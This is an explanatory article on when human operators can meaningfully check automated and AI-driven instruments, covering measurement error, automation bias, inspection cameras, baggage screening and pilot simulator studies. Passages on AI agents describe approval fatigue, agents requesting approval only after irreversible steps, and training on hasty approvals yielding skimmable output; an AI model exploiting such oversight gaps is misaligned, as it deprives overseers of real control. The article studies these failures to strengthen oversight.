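# Human oversight of automated measurement: when an operator can meaningfully check an AI-driven instrument

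## What it takes to check an instrument

Human oversight of automated measurement means assigning a person to check an instrument whose software makes decisions from the sensor's signal, rather than just displaying a number as a bathroom scale does. Many instruments in factories, aircraft and hospitals decide whether to accept a part, sound an alarm or mark a scan as suspicious, or which sample to measure next. These are automated measurement decisions. The operator is the person who checks such a decision and can, at least officially, overrule it. The aid is the system whose output the operator checks, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence (AI).

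Manufacturers, hospitals and lawmakers rely on the operator to catch the AI's mistakes. Sometimes this works, but sometimes the operator merely signs off on a decision they had no way of judging. Telling these cases apart requires examining the instrument before the operator, because the operator never sees much of what goes wrong in a measurement.

### From sensor to verdict

A kitchen scale at the end of a small mill's packing line might weigh bags of flour that should hold 500 grams. *Architecture of the mass measurement chain* (Louvel, 2016) divides the work of any measuring instrument among an interface with the measured quantity, a sensor, a transducer, a calculator and an indicator. On the scale, the interface is the pan. The bag presses on the pan and bends a small metal beam, thin strips glued to the beam change their electrical resistance as it bends, and a circuit turns that change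 into a voltage and then into a stream of numbers. Those numbers are the raw signal, meaning what the sensor recorded before software interpreted it. A chip subtracts the value it stored for the empty pan, multiplies the remainder by a conversion factor, averages for a second or so, and rounds. The display shows 503 g. A program on the packing line then compares 503 with the permitted range and lights a green lamp.

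| Stage | An error that can enter there | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Pan | The bag leans against a wall, which carries part of the weight | The leaning bag, for anyone who looks |
| Beam and circuit | An old overload has bent the beam for good, or a loose wire adds noise | Nothing for the beam; perhaps a flickering last digit for the wire |
| Software | The chip stored its "empty" value while a spoon lay on the pan | A steady number, somewhat too low |
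| Display | Coarse rounding hides small differences | The rounded number |
| Verdict | Someone left in the permitted range for another product | A green or red lamp |

The operator sees less at each step of the measuring chain. A display of 503 still distinguishes a bag near the limit from one well inside it, which a lamp cannot do. A second display does not help if it draws on the same beam. *3.10 measuring chain*, an entry in the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's international vocabulary, describes the chain as a single path of the signal from sensor to output. An error near the start of that path carries through to the output. To contradict the lamp, the operator needs independent evidence, meaning information about the bag that does not pass through the same sensor and software. A second scale would provide it, as would someone practised at judging a bag's weight by hand.

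### Errors that repetition cannot find

Suppose the operator doubts a reading and weighs the same bag ten times. The readings scatter by a gram or two. In the vocabulary of JCGM, the part of the error that varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next is random error. The part that stays constant, or varies in a predictable way, is JCGM's systematic error, and the two add up:

error of a reading = systematic error + random error

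Averaging *n* independent readings reduces the typical random error by a factor of √*n* but doesn't change the systematic error. If a scale's bent beam adds eight grams to every reading, the average of ten thousand weighings will still be about eight grams too high. Repeating a measurement is the check that comes most naturally to a suspicious person, but it only tests whether the instrument's readings are consistent with each other.

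A reference standard can expose the scale's eight-gram error. It is an object or sample whose true value is already established, which the operator measures to test the instrument. A brass weight will do for the scale. The examples in JCGM's *5.1 measurement standard* include a 1 kg mass, a buffer solution of stated acidity and a set of serum solutions with certified amounts of the hormone cortisol. Metrologists use the term more narrowly, and JCGM's *5.6 reference measurement standard* reserves it for the standard an organisation uses to calibrate its other standards. The wider sense better suits cameras, which are tested on sample parts with known flaws, and diagnostic software, which is tested on patients with a confirmed diagnosis.

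One test on the day of installation is not enough, because errors change. JCGM's *4.21 instrumental drift* defines drift as a continuous or stepwise change over time in what an instrument indicates, caused by changes in the instrument itself. A scale drifts if its beam slowly loses its spring, but not if its reading rises because the flour on it has absorbed moisture. Drift is hard for an operator to notice because each day's reading looks much like the previous day's.

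### What AI changes

The mill's rule for getting from signal to verdict fits on one line, and anyone with a pencil can redo the calculation. A camera and a neural network that sorts loaves into sound and burnt offer no such line to check. Instead of writing a rule, engineers supplied thousands of labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels. Those numbers contain the rule, but neither the operator nor the engineers can read it from them. Software that generates explanations for single outputs offers limited help. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make their decisions more accurate.

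A learned rule can also fail without warning outside the range of its examples. An overloaded kitchen scale usually shows an error code. But if a network trained only on photographs of white bread is given an image of a dark rye loaf, it still returns "sound" or "burnt", quite possibly with a high confidence score, and the verdict looks like any other on the screen. The network's error can also grow when the bakery changes its flour or somebody replaces the lamp over the belt, even though none of the network's internal numbers has changed. JCGM's definition of drift refers to causes inside the instrument and would not obviously cover this case. For AI models, it is more useful to define drift as a gradual change in error after validation, whatever the cause.

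Some instruments are run by agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and choose each step as they go. An agent running a laboratory instrument may pick the sample, set the exposure and stop when it has enough data by its own criterion. The operator then has to check both whether the reading is right and whether the agent measured the right thing, and a skipped measurement leaves no reading to check. The timing of approval requests also matters more. If the agent asks for approval after it has dissolved the last of a sample, the operator has been notified but has exercised no control, in the terms of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

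### How reliance goes wrong

People who work with an aid that is usually right tend to stop looking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a description of the aid's output as serving "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an omission error by missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, the lamp is green, so the operator misses a tear in the bag and the bag goes into the van. An operator makes a commission error by following a wrong output despite available contrary evidence, such as accepting a visibly half-empty bag because the lamp is green.

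An operator who has only the lamp to go by and passes a bag that is ten grams light is not biased, because there was no contrary evidence to overlook. A course in vigilance would not help, because nobody has given the operator anything to check the lamp against.

Complacency, which means paying less attention to an aid that has a good record, is closely related to automation bias. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably, but report that researchers disagree about whether the two are separate phenomena with different causes or overlapping products of the same attention and decision mechanisms. The dispute matters little to someone designing a control panel. It is more practical to distinguish misuse, which is relying on an aid when it is wrong, from disuse, which is rejecting it when it is right. A remedy for one can easily worsen the other. If operators hear often enough that the aid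 makes mistakes, some of them will start to reject its correct results.

Operators who check less are not necessarily lazy. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is highly reliable, it is rational to turn one's attention to other work. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise found that people are more likely to trust an output unduly when it is harder to verify.

### Bainbridge's argument

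Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial process control and included examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

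Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators lose their sense of what the process is currently doing, too. Bainbridge described manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to acquire this sense, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Takeovers also demand more skill than normal work, because they usually happen when something is wrong with the process, yet the operator has had less practice.

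Watching an instrument is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed.

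Bainbridge argued that an operator who must check a computer's decisions has been given an impossible task. A company installs the computer because it makes some decision better than the operator does, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer follows its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting the computer's.

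An operator can catch errors in an instrument that judges better than they do if they have independent evidence or a reference standard. Nobody at a mill can judge grams as well as the scale does, but anyone with a brass weight of known mass can show in seconds that the scale is wrong. An operator who has to retrace the computer's reasoning from the same data, however, needs to judge that data as well as the computer does.

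Bainbridge wrote that if a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She also wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it can no longer be controlled. To maintain operators' skills, she proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely need to step in and so get little practice.

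Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, carry the argument over to AI agents. Their position paper holds that current agent design weakens the abilities that oversight needs. The person who uses an agent must pursue a goal with it and police it at the same time, through a stream of plans, intermediate results and approval requests that arrives faster than anyone can read. Users respond by approving without paying close attention, a habit known as approval fatigue. The authors also describe a possible loop: if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, then the hasty approvals of tired people push the system towards confident, easily skimmed output that tired people approve. Among their remedies are having users record their own judgement before they see the agent's, requiring explicit verification before consequential steps, regular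 work without the aid, and planting known errors to test whether the overseer catches them. (Bainbridge had warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would cost it the operator's trust, so planted errors need some care.)

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise while a long plan is already running. The distinction is fair, but their evidence for decline under AI includes early studies, such as one of people writing essays with a language model, and programmers' own reports. The mechanism is long known and credible, but how quickly it affects someone who supervises an agent, especially one that runs instruments, remains unknown.

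### Four requirements for the person who checks

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These terms are abstract, but each becomes a fairly direct question when applied to a particular instrument.

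Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. An operator has it if rejecting a reading changes something, and changes it in time. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the person does. A button that halts the whole production line is an unattractive option but a real one.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what to do about it. For an instrument, this depends on what would look different to the operator if the reading were wrong. If a scale's beam is bent and the operator has no brass weight to test it with, nothing would look different. The operator's knowledge only has to be good enough for the purpose, and a cheap reference standard can help more with this than an elaborate display.

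Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. An operator has it if an ordinary person in that job could still attend to the screen late in an ordinary shift. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a display where little happens is also a limit on self-control.

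To have fitting intentions, the operator has to want to reduce the risk, and in practice this depends on whether they are penalized for overruling the aid. Paying operators by the bag discourages them from overruling it. Requiring a written report after every override may do the same, since people who doubt that they could justify themselves may let a questionable output stand.

On this account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control together, so an operator who lacks any one of them cannot fairly be blamed for a failure. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The experiment did not measure how many crashes a meaningful choice would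 prevent.

The four requirements do not set a threshold. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Four workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) report in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* illustrate the difficulty of judging this. People with expertise in the subject had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which left under 15 seconds for each answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one, and found that approach ineffective and frustrating. They had the relevant knowledge in principle, but too little time to use most of it.

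### When a check is meaningful

How much the operator needs also depends on the operator's task. In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the aid fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example by weighing bags another way when the scale stops working. In error detection, the aid keeps running, and the person has to notice inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy also requires the person to trust the good outputs, so that the person and the aid together do better than either alone.

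Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight by its time scale. Real-time oversight acts on single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system, as when a designer watches for drift and retrains the model. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce regulations and contracts. An operator can't see an eight-gram error in a single bag, because nobody knows the bag's true weight, but the error is plain in a weekly record of readings from a brass weight. Catching drift is therefore a job for systemic oversight, and a manager can't expect the person at the belt to do it bag by bag.

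In this framework, monitoring is a signal detection task in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Two probabilities describe any check: *h*, the chance that it changes the outcome when the aid's output is wrong, and *f*, the chance that it changes the outcome when the output is right. A check is meaningful when *h* is high and *f* is low. Spotting an error does not count toward *h* if the bag ships anyway. An operator who accepts everything has *h* = *f* = 0, and one who rejects everything has *h* = *f* = 1. An operator who rejects one bag in twenty at random has *h* = *f* = 0.05, but their records look the same as those of someone who is paying attention.

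Even a meaningful check can do more harm than good when errors are rare. If a share *p* of the aid's outputs is wrong, and the operator corrects a share *h* of the wrong outputs but overturns a share *f* of the correct ones, the check repairs *p* × *h* of all outputs and spoils (1 − *p*) × *f* of them. With an aid that errs once in a hundred times, an operator who catches nine errors in ten but also overturns one correct verdict in twenty spoils between five and six good decisions for every bad one repaired. Whether the check is still worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. It may well be when inspecting an aircraft part for cracks, but not when checking a bag of flour.

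## Inspection cameras and baggage scanners: how much a human check adds

An inspection camera can mistakenly reject a good part or pass a faulty one. Rejected parts drop into a bin and the rest go on to packing. An operator usually checks only one of these groups, and how much the check adds depends heavily on which one.

### An invented factory

In an example with invented numbers, a factory makes 10,000 steel pins, 100 of them faulty. A camera rejects 95 of the faulty pins and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. That puts 293 pins in the reject bin and sends 9,707 to packing, including 5 faulty ones.

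Two thirds of the pins in the bin are good, so the factory asks an operator to look through it. Suppose the operator correctly judges 90% of the good pins and 90% of the faulty ones. The operator rescues 0.9 × 198 ≈ 178 good pins, but also releases 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 faulty ones on average. The number of faulty pins that leave the factory, which inspectors call escapes, rises from 5 to 14.5.

This check almost triples the escapes, even though it looks meaningful within the bin, where *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. It saves about 19 good pins for each faulty one it releases. *h* is zero for the 5 faulty pins that the camera passed, because the operator never sees them.

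To find those 5, the operator has to look at all 9,707 pins the camera passed, which takes about 13.5 hours at 5 seconds per pin. An operator who finds 70% of the faults and wrongly rejects 1% of the good pins removes 3.5 faulty pins, at almost four hours of work each, and scraps 97 good ones.

| Arrangement | Pins the operator looks at | Escapes | Good pins scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0 | 5 | 198 |
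| Operator reviews the rejects | 293 | 14.5 | about 20 |
| Operator reviews the passed pins | 9,707 | 1.5 | 295 |

Even the gain of 3.5 faults is probably too high, because people and cameras tend to miss the same faults. Suppose 90 of the 100 faults are deep scratches and 10 are faint ones. The camera catches all the deep scratches and half of the faint ones. The operator catches 75% of the deep scratches and 25% of the faint ones, which is still 70 of the full 100. But all five faults that the camera passed are faint, so the operator finds an average of 1.25 of them instead of 3.5. To learn the true gain, the factory would have to test the operator on faulty pins that the camera had passed. The gain shrinks less if the operator has evidence that the camera lacks, such as the feel of a rough edge.

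### An error in every reading

Suppose the camera also measures each pin's diameter, which has to be between 9.95 and 10.05 mm, and that a shifted lens adds 0.03 mm to every reading. A pin of 9.93 mm reads 9.96 and passes. The operator sees a sharp picture of the pin and a number inside the limits, and nobody can tell by eye that the pin is 0.02 mm too thin. At the other limit, a good pin of 10.03 mm reads 10.06 and is rejected.

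An operator can detect the shift by measuring a reference part. Suppose a 10.000 mm pin reads 10.030 mm. Whether chance could explain the 0.030 mm gap depends on the camera's repeatability, which is how much its readings scatter when it measures the same pin repeatedly. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.005 mm, the reading is 0.030 / 0.005 = 6 standard deviations off. If the scatter is also normally distributed, chance would produce a gap that large about twice in a billion readings.

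Slow drift is harder to catch. A shift of 0.005 mm is only one standard deviation, so a single reading of the reference pin will often look normal. If the operator averages 25 readings, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.005 / √25 = 0.001 mm, and the same shift is now five standard deviations from the pin's known size. The factory also has to decide how often to repeat this check, because if the reference pin reads correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, every pin measured in between is suspect.

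Most of the mistakes caused by random error involve pins near the limits. Suppose a technician has fixed the lens, so that only the scatter remains. A pin of 9.948 mm is too thin, but about one reading in three will be 9.950 mm or higher, and the camera will pass it. To reduce these errors, the factory can set a guard band, a range just inside each limit where a pin needs a second measurement. With a band of 0.01 mm, the camera accepts only pins that read between 9.96 and 10.04 mm without a second measurement. It will then accept the 9.948 mm pin outright in fewer than one reading in a hundred.

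A guard band gives the operator a manageable number of doubtful pins to measure with a micrometer, instead of thousands to glance at. The second measurement has to come from a different instrument, since the same camera would repeat any systematic error. A band sized for scatter does little to protect against a large systematic error. With the shifted lens, a pin of 9.94 mm would read 9.97 mm, above the band, and pass unchecked.

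### Rare faults

The operator who reviews the passed pins finds 70% of the faults, but experiments on visual search suggest that this rate depends on how common faults are. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in the images that people searched. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

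People found 70% of the targets when one image in a hundred had a target, but among the pins that the camera has passed, only about one in 1,900 is faulty. A better camera would make the faults rarer still, and probably make the operator worse at finding them. The reject bin does not have this problem, because almost a third of its pins are faulty.

Targets are often this rare in real inspection work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in airport baggage checks and cancer screening well below 1%. Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and US airport screeners.

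Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a target. An observer may have low sensitivity, meaning that targets and harmless objects look much alike to them, or a strict criterion, meaning that they want strong evidence before they report a target. The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of targets that the observer reports, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless images that they report, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes the misses at low prevalence to a stricter criterion. The operator at the pin factory, with 70% hits and 1% false alarms, has a *d′* of about 2.85. With the same *d′* and a criterion strict enough to lower the find rate for all faults to 50%, they would reject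 only about 0.2% of the good pins. They would remove 2.5 faulty pins instead of 3.5, but scrap about 21 good ones instead of 97. If good pins matter too, this is a fairly sensible response to the odds.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the images, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the idea that people give up the search too early. The cause matters to a factory because a rest break may reduce mind wandering but won't change how much evidence an inspector needs to report a defect.

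Remedies for missed rare targets have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying people more for some targets than for others helped them find rare ones, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

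Long sessions may do less harm than Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests. That limit came from vigilance experiments, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments are brief, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the person moves on. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, but in a laboratory test reported in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), screeners maintained their performance for an hour, with or without breaks, although their threshold for reporting a threat shifted. In a four-month field study, screeners' hit rate fell over a session only when they had to analyse many images per minute. An operator with five seconds per pin may well be working at a similar pace.

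### False alarms at the airport

Airports face the reject-bin problem too. Explosives detection systems analyse the X-ray image of a cabin bag and draw a red frame around anything that might be explosive. At some airports, the screener decides from the image whether to clear the bag. At others, every flagged bag goes to a second search, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosive.

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared these arrangements with unaided screening in two experiments at two international airports. Sending every alarm to a second search led to better detection than letting screeners resolve alarms on the screen, but also to slightly more false alarms. Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without aid. The detector helped them only with bare explosives, which lack the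 telltale battery, wires and detonator and often look like a harmless lump. It helped screeners in their first year with both types of threat.

A screener's judgement can make a detector's alarms less useful. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners on a simulator with three detector settings. The details come from *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter of the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA) in Zurich. The first setting flagged 86% of the explosives and 20% of the harmless bags, so about 30% of its alarms were true. Screeners acted on 28% of its alarms. The second flagged 60% of the explosives and 5% of the harmless bags, so half of its alarms were true, and screeners acted on 48%. The third flagged 21% of the explosives and 5% of the harmless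 bags, so 30% of its alarms were true, and screeners acted on 32%.

The screeners thus followed alarms about as often as the alarms were true. They followed true alarms more often than false ones and cleared most of the false ones. But with the most sensitive detector, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. In the factory's reject bin, where 32% of the pins are faulty, an operator who released half of the faulty ones would raise the escapes from 5 to 52.5.

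Complete bombs gave a different result. Screeners found between 79% and 88% of them in all three settings, even when the detector flagged only 21%. They could recognise the parts of a bomb for themselves, so they had grounds to overrule the detector when it flagged nothing.

At a real checkpoint, a much smaller share of alarms is true than in this experiment. CASRA estimates that 1–2% of the images contain explosives, counting the simulated ones that airports plant as tests. If 1% of 10,000 bags contained explosives, the most sensitive setting would produce 86 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, so only 4% of the alarms would be true. The experiment did not test whether screeners would follow even fewer alarms when so few are true.

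The same three researchers measured both sides of the check in a later experiment. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, gave 100 professional screeners up to 15 seconds per image to look for weapons and bombs hidden in electronic devices, and analysed the results of 98. One group worked without a detector, on devices in separate trays. Two groups had a detector that flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of the harmless images, with the devices either in trays or packed inside bags. Their answers yield *h* and *f* for each kind of output:

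| What the screeners did | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared a false alarm (*h*) | 87% | 92% |
| Cleared a true alarm (*f*) | 42% | 54% |
| Caught a bomb without an alarm (*h*) | 40% | 18% |
| Rejected a harmless image without an alarm (*f*) | 9% | 3% |

With the devices inside bags, the screeners and the detector together caught about 0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 39% of the bombs, although the detector alone flagged 75%. With the devices in trays, the figure was about 54%, better than screeners managed without a detector but worse than the detector alone. If every alarm had gone to a second search that found every bomb, and the screeners had otherwise behaved the same way, the total for devices inside bags would have been 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.18 ≈ 80%.

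In the harder condition, screeners dismissed more true alarms and overlooked more bombs that had no alarm. Experts had placed the red frames by hand, so the bombs without a frame were not necessarily the ones a real detector would find hardest. A real detector might therefore leave screeners even less to find.

Huegli and colleagues recommend a second search for every alarm. Opening the bag or running a trace test provides evidence that does not depend on the X-ray image, but doing this for every alarm is practical only if false alarms are rare. CASRA considers a second search feasible for about 5% of bags without extra staff, but not for 20%.

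Telling people how often the aid is wrong does not solve the problem. The screeners in the 2022 experiment knew the detector's hit and false alarm rates and had practised with it. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this on 70 people, mostly students, who looked for mines in sonar images. Their aid was right 83% of the time, with a false alarm rate of either 12% or 24%. Participants who knew the false alarm rate trusted the aid more and kept a steadier threshold for reporting a mine, but were no better at telling mines from other objects.

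After some practice, the participants were right 84% of the time without the aid and 81% or 82% of the time with it. If their errors had been independent of the aid's, and they had weighed both sources ideally, they could have reached about 92%. The participants were novices, and half of the images contained a mine, so the result is weak evidence about experts looking for rare targets. It does show that people may gain no accuracy from an aid that is about as accurate as they are.

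An alarm can also draw attention away from a real threat. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) describes an experiment in which 112 screeners examined images where the explosives detector sometimes framed a harmless spot while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners missed more knives when these alarms were common. The effect was smaller for guns, which are larger and more uniform in shape, and screeners still found over 90% of the bombs. CASRA advises screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. An operator at the pin factory could likewise miss a crack at one end of a pin if the camera marked a harmless smudge at the other.

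Better images help more directly. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) compares flat X-ray images with three-dimensional ones that screeners can rotate and view in slices. The three-dimensional images improved detection, especially in cluttered bags, without a significant change in false alarms. These images also come from the scanner, so they cannot reveal a fault in it, but they let the screener examine more of what it recorded.

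Most of this baggage research comes from one group around CASRA, which also supplies training software for screeners. Much of it used simulators, where missing a bomb has no real consequences. Independent trials at working checkpoints would make the numbers more trustworthy.

Manufacturers are meanwhile moving towards less human checking. Smiths Detection (2026), which makes baggage scanners, announced European certification for software that detects prohibited items automatically, and said the certification cleared the way for "alarm-only screening". If screeners look only at bags that trigger an alarm, they will be unable to catch what the software missed, like the operator at the reject bin.

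### Planted test images

Airports plant images of threats to make targets less rare and to measure how well screeners detect them. In about 1–4% of cases, threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that this also gives screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

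A few planted images are not enough to judge a screener. Buser analysed a large set of airport data and found that a reasonably reliable score takes about 100 planted images per screener. If 2% of the images are planted, each screener has to view about 5,000 bags to reach that number. At the pin factory, planting one fault per hundred passed pins would yield about 97 tests in a batch of 9,707. An operator who found 70% of them would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a careful operator from a careless one but too large to separate two fairly good ones.

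The planted items also have to look real. Buser cites a finding by Riz à Porta and colleagues that about a third of the projected images look unrealistic, so a screener might notice that an image is fake without recognizing the weapon in it. To check for this, Buser compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people try to carry real threat items through the checkpoint. Buser concluded that the scores can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect threats.

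An image inserted by software tests only the operator, because it bypasses the scanner's sensor. A factory can test both the camera and the operator by putting a real faulty pin on the belt. Using a faulty pin that the camera is known to pass would test the operator on the faults the camera misses. The factory then has to make sure it recovers every planted pin.

### Graded alarms

An aid can also show how likely a fault is instead of giving only a yes or no. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system checked containers, 30% of which were faulty. For each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no information beyond the alert.

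All the systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. When the system had a single red alarm that was right 43% of the time, students responded to 38 of the 68 alerts. A three-stage system split the alerts into red alarms that were right 88% of the time and yellow warnings that were right 29% of the time. Students responded to all 16 red alarms but only 12 of the 52 yellow warnings. A four-stage system added an amber warning that was right half the time. Students responded to 12 of the 18 amber warnings and one of the 34 yellow ones.

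Graded alarms reduced the number of needless repairs. Judging by how often each alert was right, about 22 of the 38 repairs under the single alarm would have been needless, compared with about 10 under the three-stage system and 9 under the four-stage one. But Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in how many faulty containers the students missed. They suggest that students using the four-stage system may have treated yellow as green, in which case a single alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well.

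The payment scheme partly explains the misses. Students lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair, so the best strategy was to ignore any alert that was right less than half the time. An airport would set very different penalties for a missed bomb and an unnecessary search. The students also had no way to investigate a yellow warning, so they could only guess. At the pin factory, a yellow lamp could mark pins with readings in the guard band for a check with the micrometer.

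## Flight simulator tests: pilots and a false engine-fire warning

Baggage screeners have little besides the scanner's own image to help them judge its alarms. Airline pilots get on-screen messages from a warning computer that reads the aircraft's sensors, and they can check each message against several other instruments. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, some of them at NASA's Ames Research Center, used flight simulators to test whether people make this check when the computer is wrong. Much of what researchers now say about automation bias goes back to these experiments.

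### The false message

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. At one point during the flight, the crew-alerting system announced an engine fire, although the engine was working and no other instrument showed a fire.

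All or nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that a message from the alerting system was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew what to check and where to find it, believed that checking was necessary, and had the power to leave the engine running. Of the four requirements Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, the one most clearly missing is self-control, which includes attention.

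When asked why they had shut down the engine, many of the pilots also falsely remembered other indicators confirming the fire. The researchers called this phantom memory and found it again in their 2001 study of two-person crews. Two of those crews left the engine running, and both knew that no other indicator had shown a fire. An airline or factory therefore can't rely on asking operators after an error whether they checked the instruments. A record of which displays they opened would be better evidence, though it wouldn't show what they took in.

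Responses to the false fire warning show that experienced pilots make commission errors (following a wrong output despite contrary evidence), but they do not show how the pilots would have done with less automation. Aviation Today reports a simulator comparison by other researchers that comes closer to answering that question. In that comparison, 25% of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews with auto-sensing equipment.

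### The same events with and without an aid

Omission errors need a comparison group even more, because people also overlook things when they have no aid. Skitka and two colleagues provided one in an experiment with 80 students, published in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

The students sat at a computer that imitated some of a pilot's tasks. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge's needle entered a red zone. If nobody responded, the needle returned to normal after ten seconds. They faced 100 such events over eight flights, which totalled a little more than an hour.

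Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid was highly reliable but could make mistakes, and that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid gave correct instructions for 88 events, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions for the other six. The other half of the students used only the map and gauges.

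Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events and noticed 59%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65%, which doesn't match the averages.) Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events and noticed 97%. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

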